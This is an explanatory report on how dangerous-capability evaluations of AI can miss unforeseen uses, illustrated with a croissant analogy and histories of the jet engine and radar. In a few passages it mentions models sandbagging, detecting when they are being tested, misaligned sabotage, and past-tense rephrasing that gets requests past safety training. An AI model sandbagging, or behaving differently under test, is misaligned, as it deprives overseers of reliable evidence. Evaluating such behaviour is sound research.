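# Missed uses of new technologies, and what they imply for dangerous capability evaluations of AI

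## What does a dangerous capability evaluation test, and how could it miss a use?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on such evaluations.

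Someone has to think of a harm before anyone can test for it. More than once, experts have seen a new technology work, or had sound evidence that it could, and still failed to foresee how people would use it. Jet engines, radar, tanks and aircraft carriers are the standard military examples. It is an open question whether tests of AI models can anticipate harmful uses that nobody has yet invented.

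A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has thought of a purpose for it. A *use* is a purpose to which someone puts a capability, usually together with other tools, people and organisation. For example, translating Portuguese is a capability, and one use of it is swindling Portuguese pensioners from a call centre abroad, which also takes telephone numbers, a bank account and staff. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a capability as dangerous only when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. An evaluator therefore needs a use in mind to call a capability dangerous. The test measures a capability, but evaluators choose which capabilities to test based on the uses they have thought of.

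### From a feared harm to a decision about release

Real evaluations cover tasks such as growing pathogens and breaking into computer networks. This section uses baking croissants as a stand-in. Suppose a government fears croissants and wants to know whether a new AI model would let untrained people bake them well enough to sell.

The evaluators first define the harm precisely. "Good enough to sell" might mean that two out of three professional bakers would put the batch in their own shop window. Then they write a threat model, which is an account of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. The person in this threat model is a beginner with a home oven and a free weekend, who has to find a recipe, buy flour and butter, mix a dough, fold cold butter into it in thin layers, let it rise and bake it. The AI model adds nothing to the first step, because recipes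 are easy to find online. Beginners fail at the folding. The butter melts or the dough tears, and they cannot tell from the result which happened. A model that could identify the fault from a photograph of the failed croissant would remove that obstacle.

CSIS pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the money, skill, materials and helpers the actor already has, plus whatever the model supplies. How much difference the model makes therefore depends heavily on the actor. If the task were baking, an unemployed pastry chef would already be at the gate, and the model would make no difference. Someone without an oven would stay below it, however good the model's advice.

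Next, the evaluators turn the steps into tasks they can score. The cheapest option is a multiple-choice quiz in which the model looks at two hundred photographs of failed croissants and picks the fault in each from four options. It costs more to have the model write a complete plan for the weekend and ask professional bakers to grade it. The most expensive option is an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the AI model. Fifty beginners bake with the model's help, fifty bake with only the internet, and the bakers judge the results.

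These methods can give different results. In one biological study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed the multi-stage work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may not hold for current ones, but scoring written plans still doesn't measure whether people can carry them out.

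A score also means little without knowing how the evaluation was set up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks evaluations into their components. The evaluator has to fix the version of the system, its tools and computing budget, the inputs, what counts as a good answer, how to turn that into a number, and what to compare the number with. For example, a score of 80 per cent on the croissant quiz is less alarming if any keen amateur gets 75.

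The next step is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that names the right fault half the time when simply shown the picture may do far better if it first reasons step by step, or if it answers ten times and submits its best attempt. It may also refuse to discuss pastry because its developer trained it to, so some evaluators test a "helpful-only" version without the refusals. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that grew out of a May 2026 meeting of scientists, companies and officials, describes this practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed its standard for how much elicitation effort is enough. In October 2024 it replaced a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation with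 a general requirement to match the effort it expects of potential adversaries, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks.

The evaluators compare the result with a threshold. For croissants, the threshold might be that beginners with the model succeed as often as people who have taken a week's course. Real thresholds tend to be less precise. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No quiz score is equivalent to that description, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets it.

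Often a developer concludes only that it can't rule a capability out. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments of a forthcoming model called Astra, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A developer can even cross a threshold without a test result that shows it. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

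Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. The croissant model, for example, might be sold with a filter that blocks photographs of pastry. Most developers write down beforehand what they will do, as an "if-then" commitment. According to the summary in the Safety Report (Bengio et al.), OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards and security controls if a model has a "high" capability. If the capability is "critical", it calls for a halt to further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard.

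### Which harms are on the lists

Everything above follows from the first step, the choice of harm. What do the leading developers choose?

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds. One concerns models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. A third concerns misaligned AI systems, which do not behave as their developers intended, in positions where they could carry out serious sabotage. The fourth concerns AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself, though for now the company's evaluations cover only AI research.

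The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind has the longest of the three lists. According to Bengio and colleagues in the Safety Report, version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and misalignment.

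The lists overlap heavily, but the differences are not trivial. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company deals with persuasion outside the framework, through its specification of how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a separate category for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for them and leaves some concerns to other documents. All three companies are well staffed and study much the same technology, so their lists would probably agree more if evidence alone determined what belongs on them.

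OpenAI has published the most explicit rule for choosing which capabilities to evaluate. A capability must pose a danger that is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI places areas that might cause severe harm but do not yet qualify in "Research Categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. These include nuclear and radiological risks, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

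A use that nobody has thought of fails this rule, because nobody can call a path to harm plausible, or build a measurement for it, before somebody has described it. Some filter is reasonable, since a company has finite staff and the list would otherwise fill up with far-fetched ideas. But this filter limits the list to what people could already imagine and measure when they wrote it.

The lists do change. In October 2024 Anthropic changed autonomous replication from a threshold that triggered stricter safeguards to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it added another for helping moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes. The company also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because, it wrote, "Predefined tests may miss emerging risks". It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and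 each must give the criteria the company used to choose which threat models to assess.

That requirement is useful because much depends on those criteria. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Any argument of this form needs such a premise, since good results against the wrong list of threats prove little. Testing the model can do less to support this premise than any of the others.

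### Three ways to miss a use

Back to the croissants. Suppose the model passes its evaluation, the company releases it, and trouble follows. What went wrong?

Evaluators may have the right harm on their list but test for it badly. Suppose they show the model each photograph once, take its first answer, and record a mediocre score. Users then discover that the model does very well if it can zoom in and think for a minute. This is called *weak elicitation*, and it happens in practice. In the public history of its policy (Anthropic 2026), Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A newer difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, describes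 outside testers who saw so much of this in one Claude model that they concluded their tests could not give reliable evidence about its alignment.

Evaluators could also miss a use even if their elicitation was excellent. They might find that the model can infer from a photograph of a croissant how the baker made it, record 95% accuracy, and add a filter to stop beginners from learning to bake. A bakery chain could then photograph its rivals' pastries through the shop window and have the model work out their secret methods. The filter would miss this because it looks for failed croissants, and the rivals' croissants are perfect. The evaluators would have measured the capability correctly, but trade espionage would be an *unlisted use*, a harmful use that is on no evaluator's list of threats when the model is tested.

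In a third case, both the list and the measurement were sound at the time of the evaluation, but circumstances later changed. The evaluators concluded that the model gave superb advice but that beginners would still ruin the dough through clumsy handling. Six months later, a manufacturer released a cheap kitchen machine that folds butter into dough under software control. The model had not changed, but beginners no longer had to fold the dough by hand. The machine is a *complement*, meaning a second technology or practice without which the first has little value for a given use. CSIS advises government agencies to require recurring evaluations, and reassessment when a model's performance changes materially. Regular re-testing might catch a complement that appears after the first evaluation, but re-testing only when the model changes would not.

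Unlisted uses and late complements can overlap, since a new complement may open up a use that nobody had listed. Evaluators who suspect weak elicitation know roughly what to do, which is to test harder, with better tools, for the harm they have already named. Unlisted uses and late complements have no such obvious remedy, and the report focuses on them from here on.

### The evaluation gap

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call part of this problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Models often do worse at practical work than their test scores suggest, but a model can also do damage that its scores did not indicate.

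They trace the gap to three limitations. Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Even a sound benchmark may not predict how a model behaves with real users. In one study they cite, models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Finally, testing before release cannot reveal every future failure, because people use the models in so many ways.

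That third limitation comes closest to unlisted uses, but the example given for it is a new way to cause a harm already on the list. Researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Elsewhere, the Safety Report states more directly that evaluations fail to capture risks from the use of AI in new domains and for novel tasks. The "evaluation gap" is therefore broader than missed uses. It also includes bad benchmarks and unrepresentative users, so a developer could narrow it considerably without getting better at foreseeing uses.

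Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore Consensus that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment. Testers try only some of the things that people might try, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst that the model could do, which may be much worse.

The word "given" limits the statement to a harm that somebody has already named, and even then a clean result does not show that the model is safe. Testers have not looked for a use that nobody has named, so they do not have even a lower bound for it.

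Because AI models are so recent, most settled cases of experts overlooking a technology's uses come from older technologies. Many of these cases come with records of what informed people knew and expected at the time. We can use those records to study what people missed and whether a better test would have revealed it.

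## Why did engine experts reject the jet engine?

Between the world wars, aeroplanes used propellers turned by piston engines much like those in cars. Engineers and officials who understood these engines well rejected proposals for jet propulsion, some as late as 1940, after a German jet had flown in August 1939. Several of them recorded their reasons, and one left his full calculations, so we can look for the step where they went wrong.

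### How a turbojet works

A propeller and a jet both drive an aeroplane forward by throwing air backward, but a jet throws less air much faster. In a turbojet, air enters at the front and a compressor squeezes it. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, a bladed wheel on the same shaft as the compressor. The turbine takes just enough energy from the gas to keep the compressor turning. The gas then leaves as a jet through a nozzle at the back.

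A gas turbine consists of a compressor, a burner and a turbine, and engineers knew about gas turbines long before anyone flew one. According to Crang's *A Short History of the Gas Turbine*, the machine had been workable but uneconomic for almost as long as the steam turbine had existed. The compressor uses up most of the turbine's work. If a perfect turbine would deliver 200 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 100, then at 70 per cent efficiency the turbine delivers 140 and the compressor needs 143, so the engine can't keep itself running. A fairly modest improvement in both parts, to 80 per cent, makes the engine useful, because the turbine then delivers 160 units and the compressor needs 125, which leaves 35 to spare.

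Hotter gas would also have helped, but the metals of the time could not withstand it. Frank Whittle, the Royal Air Force officer who designed Britain's first jet engine, described this limit as the main argument against the gas turbine. In his 1945 lecture, *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, he recalled that people tended to assume the low efficiencies of existing turbines and compressors were inevitable.

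### Buckingham's arithmetic

In the early 1920s the US Army's air engineers asked the National Bureau of Standards to study jet propulsion. The physicist Edgar Buckingham did the work and signed his report in March 1922. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aviation research body, published it among its reports for 1923.

Buckingham's *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* analysed a machine in which a piston engine, rather than a turbine, drove a piston compressor that fed a combustion chamber and a nozzle. He compared its fuel consumption with that of an ordinary engine and propeller delivering the same useful power. The jet needed about ten times as much fuel at 100 mph, five times as much at 200 mph, four times at 250 mph, and three times at 350 mph, the highest speed he considered. (The usual summary, five times as much fuel at up to 250 mph, slightly overstates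 the figure for 250 mph.) The combined engine and compressor would also weigh at least 50% more than an aircraft engine of the same power and have about twice as many moving parts. Buckingham saw no prospect that jet propulsion of this sort would "ever be of practical value, even for military purposes".

Buckingham understood why the jet performed so badly. It turned heat into motion better than an engine and propeller did, but its exhaust left the nozzle at about a mile per second, so most of the energy stayed in the exhaust instead of pushing the aeroplane.

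Propulsive efficiency measures that loss. It is the useful work done on the aeroplane, divided by the kinetic energy that the engine adds to the air. Each kilogram of air gives a push equal to the jet speed minus the flight speed, and multiplying by the flight speed gives the useful work. The energy added is half the difference between the squares of the two speeds. If we ignore the small mass of the fuel, dividing one by the other gives:

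propulsive efficiency = 2 / (1 + jet speed / flight speed)

Here the jet speed is relative to the aeroplane. With a 1,300 mph jet, an aeroplane flying at 250 mph has an efficiency of 2 / (1 + 5.2), or about 0.32. At 500 mph the efficiency is 2 / (1 + 2.6), or about 0.56. Buckingham's much faster jet, at roughly 3,600 mph, would have an efficiency of only 0.13 at 250 mph and 0.24 at 500 mph.

So a jet engine wastes less of its energy the faster the aeroplane flies, and a slower exhaust wastes less than a faster one. Buckingham knew both facts, and his tables show the jet's fuel penalty shrinking with speed. The tables stop at 350 mph because nobody had yet flown at 250. He also assumed that a propeller would be 70 per cent efficient at any flying speed. But propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and this happens over the range of flying speeds in which the jet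 improves.

His arithmetic was sound for the machine and speeds he chose, but he was wrong to use the word "ever" in his conclusion. He limited that conclusion to jets "of the sort here considered", but he also advised against building any such apparatus until somebody had shown that add-on devices could multiply a jet's thrust.

NACA's own staff did not return to the problem until sixteen years later. In February 1939, researchers at its Langley laboratory in Virginia began to recalculate for speeds near 500 mph, because propeller aircraft were now approaching speeds that Buckingham had not thought reasonable. Ellis and Brown, in *NACA Investigation of a Jet-Propulsion System Applicable to Flight*, report that the degree of compression made surprisingly little difference to overall efficiency, which removed the need for a large, heavy compressor. The researchers considered driving the compressor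 with a gas turbine but chose a piston engine, because it was dependable and a turbine would add one more experimental part.

### Fedden, Whittle and Pavlecka

In 1933 Roy Fedden, an engineer at the Bristol Aeroplane Company, published an article titled "Next Decade's Aero Engines Will Be Advanced But Not Radical". He expected any radically different engine to appear in cars first, probably, and only later in aircraft. Dawson (1991), in the NASA history *Engines and Innovation*, treats this prediction as mistaken. Fedden was wrong about cars but more accurate about timing, since British squadrons did not begin to receive jet fighters until July 1944, more than a decade after his article.

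Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930 and offered the idea to the Air Ministry, the government department responsible for the Royal Air Force. The ministry turned him down because it considered the practical difficulties of a gas turbine too great. Several firms refused for the same reason, and Whittle acknowledged that an industrial depression was a bad time to sell expensive ideas. He gave up hope of building the engine and let the patent lapse.

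He had nonetheless seen three reasons why a gas turbine would do better in an aeroplane than on the ground:

- The air at high altitude is very cold. Cold air takes less work to compress, so more of the turbine's work is left over.
- The aeroplane's forward speed rams air into the intake, which does part of the compressing with very little loss.
- The turbine has only to drive the compressor. The rest of the expansion happens in the nozzle, where turbine losses do not apply.

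In 1935 two former RAF officers offered to help Frank Whittle find money. The investors wanted an independent opinion, which came from M. L. Bramson, a consulting engineer. The Engineering Case Library's *"This Must Be Done!" (B)* reprints his report of October 1935 and his recollections from 1968. Bramson remembered doubting the idea of flying without a propeller and distrusting anything based on a gas turbine. He changed his mind after two weeks with the calculations. Whittle wanted to use the energy in the exhaust, whereas earlier designers had wanted power from the turbine's shaft.

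Bramson checked a design for a small aeroplane flying at 500 mph at 69,000 feet. The air there is about -53°C, and the aeroplane's forward speed alone would raise the air's pressure by almost half before it reached the compressor. Buckingham had calculated the same ram effect for flight near the ground and found that it saved at most about 1.5 per cent of the fuel. Bramson put the design's propulsive efficiency at 48 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent at 125 mph at sea level, and both figures agree with the formula above. Overall, the engine would turn about 17 per cent of the fuel's heat into useful work at high speed and altitude, but less than 5 per cent when flying low and slowly. Whittle's assumed compressor efficiency of 80 per cent was optimistic, but Bramson found that high-altitude flight would still be possible if the compressor and turbine were each only 60 per cent efficient.

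The investors funded the project. The Air Ministry examined the proposal again, said the engine was unlikely ever to be of military use, and saw no need to keep it secret, but the ministry let Whittle, still a serving officer, spend six hours a week on the project.

Whittle's first engine ran on 12 April 1937. It accelerated out of control several times, and its compressor performed far below expectations. In Germany, Hans von Ohain, a young physicist working for the aircraft builder Ernst Heinkel, had already run a simple demonstration engine in March. An aeroplane with a von Ohain engine made the first turbojet flight on 27 August 1939, and a British jet followed on 15 May 1941.

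In the mid-1930s, American engineers rejected a gas turbine that Vladimir Pavlecka, head of structural research at Douglas Aircraft, had been working on since 1933. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), Douglas sent his proposal to the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, which passed it on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Engineers at both places agreed that the engine would not work, and that it would have no use even if it did. When Pavlecka approached the US Navy in 1940, an officer asked how the Navy was supposed to fly fire-spitting aeroplanes from wooden decks.

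This version deserves some caution because the article draws heavily on Pavlecka's own memories and its chronology is unreliable in at least one place. It describes General Hap Arnold, the head of the US Army's air arm, watching a British jet fly a month after its first flight, but Dawson, working from Arnold's papers, dates his visit to April 1941, before the jet first flew. Still, the verdict on Pavlecka is believable, because other engineers held much the same opinions at the time. That verdict did not last, and by 1941 Pratt & Whitney had supported work on a jet design by Andrew Kalitinsky, who was at MIT.

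### Fifteen pounds per horsepower

Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* includes the best-known anecdote about the jet engine among its many examples of people failing to foresee how far an invention would improve. According to Rosenberg, the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee in 1940 to assess gas turbines for aircraft. The committee judged them quite impractical because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when piston engines weighed little more than one. Within a year, the British were operating a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

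This story doesn't fit the record very well. The committee's report, submitted to the Secretary of the Navy on 10 June 1940, is titled *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (National Academy of Sciences, 1940). Two US Navy officers, Simpson and Sawyer (1950), also describe an inquiry into ships in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*. By their account, the committee studied the question for almost two years and then recommended a naval gas turbine programme, including the construction of a turbine that could run continuously at 1,500°F. The Navy agreed, and in December 1940 it ordered a 3,500-horsepower laboratory unit from the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers.

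A weight of 15 pounds per horsepower would not have ruled out a turbine for a warship, since Simpson and Sawyer give about 16 as typical for a destroyer's steam machinery. The officers' account does not exclude the possibility that the committee made a separate remark about aircraft. But Rosenberg's source for the story is a 1941 document from the Navy's Bureau of Ships, and he does not quote the committee. The claim that the committee was asked about aircraft and said no should not count as established until someone produces its own words on the subject.

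The British figure also needs care, because a jet's horsepower depends on its speed. According to the magazine, the engine that flew in May 1941 weighed 623 pounds and produced 850 pounds of thrust. If it kept all that thrust at 334 mph, it delivered about 757 horsepower, or 0.8 pounds of engine weight per horsepower. That is double Rosenberg's figure but still far below 15.

If the 15-pound figure did come from the committee, the story shows experts applying a weight estimate made for one use of a machine to another. Ship's machinery has to last for years and save fuel. In 1950 Simpson and Sawyer treated two pounds per horsepower as a cautious estimate for turbines of the aircraft type, which needed to last only about 500 hours. A weight estimate is of little use for judging what a fighter could carry unless it accounts for how long the engine must last. The anecdote cannot support the stronger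 claim that a panel of eminent scientists studied the jet engine and rejected it while one was already flying.

### A committee without the engine makers

The United States did set up a committee on jets, and its mistakes are better documented. In February 1941, after reports of European work on jet propulsion, Arnold asked Vannevar Bush, the chairman of NACA, to form one. Bush chose William Durand, an 82-year-old authority on propellers and aerodynamics, to lead it. Bush wanted independent minds, and he left out the main makers of piston engines, Pratt & Whitney, Wright and Allison. The committee instead included General Electric's steam turbine division and two other steam turbine makers, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers.

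Dawson infers that Bush distrusted the engine firms because of their interest in the status quo. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* (2012) gives a more innocent explanation, that those firms got no turbine contracts because the Army thought they were too busy with war production. But according to Dawson, the steam turbine makers were just as busy.

Bush's precaution had a drawback. Designers could choose between two kinds of compressor. A centrifugal compressor flings air outward from a spinning wheel, and engine makers already used it in superchargers, the pumps that feed a piston engine extra air at altitude. An axial compressor pushes air straight back through several rows of blades. It is slimmer and can in principle reach higher pressures, but it is much harder to build. Whittle and von Ohain both began with the centrifugal type because it was simpler, and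 both expected to move to the axial type later.

The Durand committee chose axial compressors, which its steam turbine firms were familiar with and Langley had already built. Because of British secrecy, Durand also wrongly believed that the British engine was axial. Axial compressors did eventually prevail, and Germany was mass-producing an axial jet engine by 1944, but they were the wrong choice for a country that had started late and needed engines quickly. Blades vibrated and broke off, and only Westinghouse's design reached flight testing before the war ended. Meanwhile, General Electric's supercharger division copied Whittle's centrifugal engine from British plans, and two of the copies powered an American jet in October 1942.

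Durand and Bush also backed Langley's piston-driven hybrid. Bush wrote that he could find no flaw in its designers' arguments. The committee dropped it in April 1943, before it had flown. *Missed Opportunities* (Negrel, 1989) attributes NACA's failure to its committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology. The hybrid fits that strategy well, since it was an attempt to make a jet with an engine people already trusted.

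### Did the inventors foresee the limits of the propeller?

Historians disagree about what Whittle and von Ohain saw that the engine experts did not. Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that aerodynamic knowledge drove the invention. On this view, the inventors foresaw that propellers would fail at high speeds and looked for a new kind of engine before the old kind had reached its limit.

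Some evidence supports this. At a congress in Rome in 1935, the world's leading aerodynamicists seriously discussed flying faster than sound, which no propeller aircraft could do. Von Ohain later said that this discussion should have terrified the engine makers, who took no notice. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of NACA's work on jets, links the agency's interest in radically different engines to the dangerous loss of control that aircraft suffered near the speed of sound. Bramson's report also started from the limits of the propeller, but his concern was thin air. At 69,000 feet, a propeller would have to be impractically large.

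Dawson objects that there is little evidence that the problem of propeller tips nearing the speed of sound influenced either inventor's decision. She thinks the jet engine's simplicity attracted them. Designers who wanted more power from a piston engine had added cylinders, then superchargers, then coolers for the superchargers, making the engine increasingly complicated. Von Ohain wanted an engine that burned its fuel continuously and suited an aeroplane's motion through the air. Neither man had been trained in the car-engine tradition. Von Ohain told Dawson in 1987 that he agreed with her, but he was recalling a decision made half a century earlier.

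Dawson seems more convincing than Constant about where the idea came from. Whittle filed his patent more than five years before the Rome congress and Bramson's report, so neither is evidence of what first led him to the idea. But the limits of propellers were a large part of why the engine was worth building, and anybody deciding whether to pay for one should have asked about them. Constant's argument is stronger about what the experts should have noticed than about what the inventors were thinking.

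### Was it a failure to foresee a use?

Everyone who rejected the jet engine knew it was meant to drive an aeroplane, but most doubted that it would work well enough. They underestimated how much compressors, turbines and metals would improve. Turbine blades needed alloys that could survive the heat, and those became available only around the middle of 1942, when blades could run for more than 25 hours. The alloys were a complement in this report's sense, and no test of an engine in 1930 could have included them.

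The choice of what to measure does depend partly on how an engine will be used. Buckingham judged the jet mainly by its fuel consumption, which matters a lot to an airline, but a fighter pilot may care more about a few minutes of very high speed. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* makes this point about the American experts, who knew that the best early gas turbine design by General Electric's Sanford Moss used four times as much fuel per horsepower as a piston engine. Ellis and Brown add that military piston engines at full power were already taking in about twice the petrol they needed for combustion, so air forces had shown that they would use extra fuel to gain speed. The Air Ministry's opinion that Whittle's engine was unlikely to have military uses and the reported verdict that Pavlecka's would have nothing useful to do come closest to a real failure to foresee a use.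 In May 1944 Arnold wrote that the German jet's one mission was to get at the bombers, and that it would pass American fighters so fast that their pilots would barely see it.

A more careful test would not have corrected the experts' mistake. If someone had built Buckingham's machine in 1923, it would have burned about as much fuel as he said, and Whittle's first engine disappointed even the people who believed in it. The useful step was to repeat the calculation for an aeroplane that did not yet exist, flying higher and faster than any then in service, and then work out how poorly the parts could perform before the idea failed. Bramson did that in two weeks, using pencil-and-paper methods that had been available to everyone who rejected the engine.

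## Why did radar wait three decades after its first demonstration?

Most people who turned down the jet engine doubted that it would ever work well enough, but radar had been shown to work long before anyone adopted it. A German inventor detected ships by radio in front of shipping companies in 1904, and two American engineers proposed detecting enemy vessels in a similar way in 1922, but no navy had a practical set before the late 1930s. Was the equipment too poor, or did people fail to see what it was for?

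A radar set sends out radio waves and picks up the small part that an object reflects. If it sends them in short pulses, the operator can time how long each echo takes to return. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that arrives after 100 microseconds has travelled 30 kilometres there and back, and the object is 15 kilometres away. The echo is very faint because the energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. Its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the power. If the transmitter runs continuously, the operator has no pulses to time. The echo mixes with the direct signal, and the combined signal strengthens and weakens as the target moves. The operator can tell from this flutter that something is there, but not how far away it is.

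### A ship detector without customers

Christian Hülsmeyer was 22 when he applied for a patent, in April 1904, on a device to stop ships from colliding in fog. He called it the Telemobiloskop. J. V. Wierdsma, the head of the Holland-America Line, invited him to show it at a conference of the main Atlantic shipping companies. Bauer (2005), in *Christian Hülsmeyer and about the early days of radar inventions*, reconstructs what followed, largely from the shipping line's archive. On 9 June Hülsmeyer set up his apparatus on a small steamer in Rotterdam harbour. According to the conference minutes, it responded every time a vessel passed, and the trial proved the principle correct. Dutch newspapers even suggested a use in war, on the grounds that metal objects reflect waves both above and below the water. (They were wrong about below, since seawater absorbs radio waves.)

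Hülsmeyer's transmitter made its waves with an electric spark. The receiver stood next to it behind a metal screen, so that only reflected waves could reach it. Its detector was a coherer, a small tube whose electrical resistance dropped when a radio wave arrived. Current then flowed and set off an alarm, and a little hammer tapped the tube to reset it. The coherer acted only as a switch, so it could not strengthen a weak echo, and no electronic amplifier existed in 1904. The receiver also had no tuning, so lightning or another ship's radio could trigger the alarm. By then other inventors knew how to build tuned circuits, but Bauer points out that Ferdinand Braun and Guglielmo Marconi held important patents on them.

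The device could not measure distance either. Hülsmeyer patented a method of tilting the beam until the echo was strongest, then calculating the distance from the angle. The trigonometry is correct, but the method would not have worked at sea. From a mast 20 metres above the water, the angles for ships at three and five kilometres differ by about 0.15 degrees, which is far too little for his small reflectors to distinguish.

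In September his business partner offered the Holland-America Line a larger apparatus with a range of about two miles. Two liners steaming towards each other at 20 knots each would cover that distance in about three minutes. The new trial, off the Hook of Holland, failed. When the shipping companies met again in June 1905, one delegate reported that the principle itself had proved wrong, although the previous year's minutes had called it correct.

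Bauer also describes how the Marconi company made ship radio expensive and tried to shut out competitors. It leased its sets instead of selling them, and its contract with the insurance market Lloyd's barred Lloyd's signal stations from using any other maker's equipment until 1915. That must have made it harder for a small firm to sell ships a second device. But the shipping companies understood what the Telemobiloskop was for, and they had a reasonable excuse for not buying it, since it had failed its second trial.

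### Taylor's letter

The American case is harder to excuse. Allison (1981) recounts it in *New Eye for the Navy*, drawing on the files of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. In September 1922, shortly before the laboratory opened, Albert Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young were testing high-frequency radio for the US Navy. They put a receiver on a sea wall across the Potomac from their transmitter and noticed the signal slowly fading in and out as a wooden steamer, the *Dorchester*, came up the river.

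Within days Taylor wrote to the Navy's Bureau of Engineering to ask for support. He suggested that destroyers in a line several miles apart could detect an enemy vessel passing between any two of them, "irrespective of fog, darkness or smoke screen". He admitted that he could not yet tell whether the idea was practical. The bureau never answered, and Taylor and Young dropped the subject for eight years.

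According to Howeth (1963), in *Post-War Research and Development of Radio Communication Equipment*, Taylor spoke at the time of detecting both ships and aircraft, but the passage Allison quotes from the letter mentions only ships. The difference matters because aircraft turned out to be the more urgent target.

Allison blames the bureau's decision, rather than any technical obstacle, for stopping the work. Stanford Hooper, who ran the bureau's radio division, later said that he and his colleagues had thought such a system impractical because no tube could generate the short waves it needed, and that they had little money and more pressing projects. Howeth's account of sharp cuts in naval spending after the Washington arms limitation treaty supports the point about money.

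Allison then concedes several points in Hooper's favor. High-frequency radio was immature, and a project begun in 1922 might have failed, or produced a device so clumsy that the Navy lost interest in better versions. Taylor and Young also did not press their case very hard. The bureau did stop the work, but nobody can know whether radar would have arrived sooner if it had approved the project.

### From flutter to pulses

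On 24 June 1930 Young and his colleague Lawrence Hyland were testing radio beams for guiding aircraft to an airfield. Hyland's meter swung up and down whenever an aeroplane flew through the beam. By then they worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which had some research money of its own, so they could investigate without asking the bureau. Taylor sent the bureau an eleven-page report in November. In January 1931, after a second letter from the laboratory's acting director, the bureau approved a project to detect enemy ships and aircraft by radio, but supplied no money for new staff. For three years nobody worked on the project full time.

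The early equipment used continuous waves. Under favourable conditions it could detect aircraft nearly 50 miles from the transmitter, but the transmitter and receiver had to be far apart. Boslaugh explains in *Birth of Radio Location in the United States Navy* that even a large ship was too short to keep the outgoing signal from swamping the receiver. The Navy therefore suggested in 1932 that the Army might place such stations around an area it wanted to defend.

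William Blair, who directed the Army's Signal Corps Laboratories, had already seen the system and thought little of it, because it showed that aircraft were present but not where they were. His laboratories were trying to detect aircraft by infrared instead, which turned out not to work through fog or cloud. Blair had himself proposed detecting aircraft by radio in 1926, but the artillery and ordnance branches had replied that their sound detectors were good enough.

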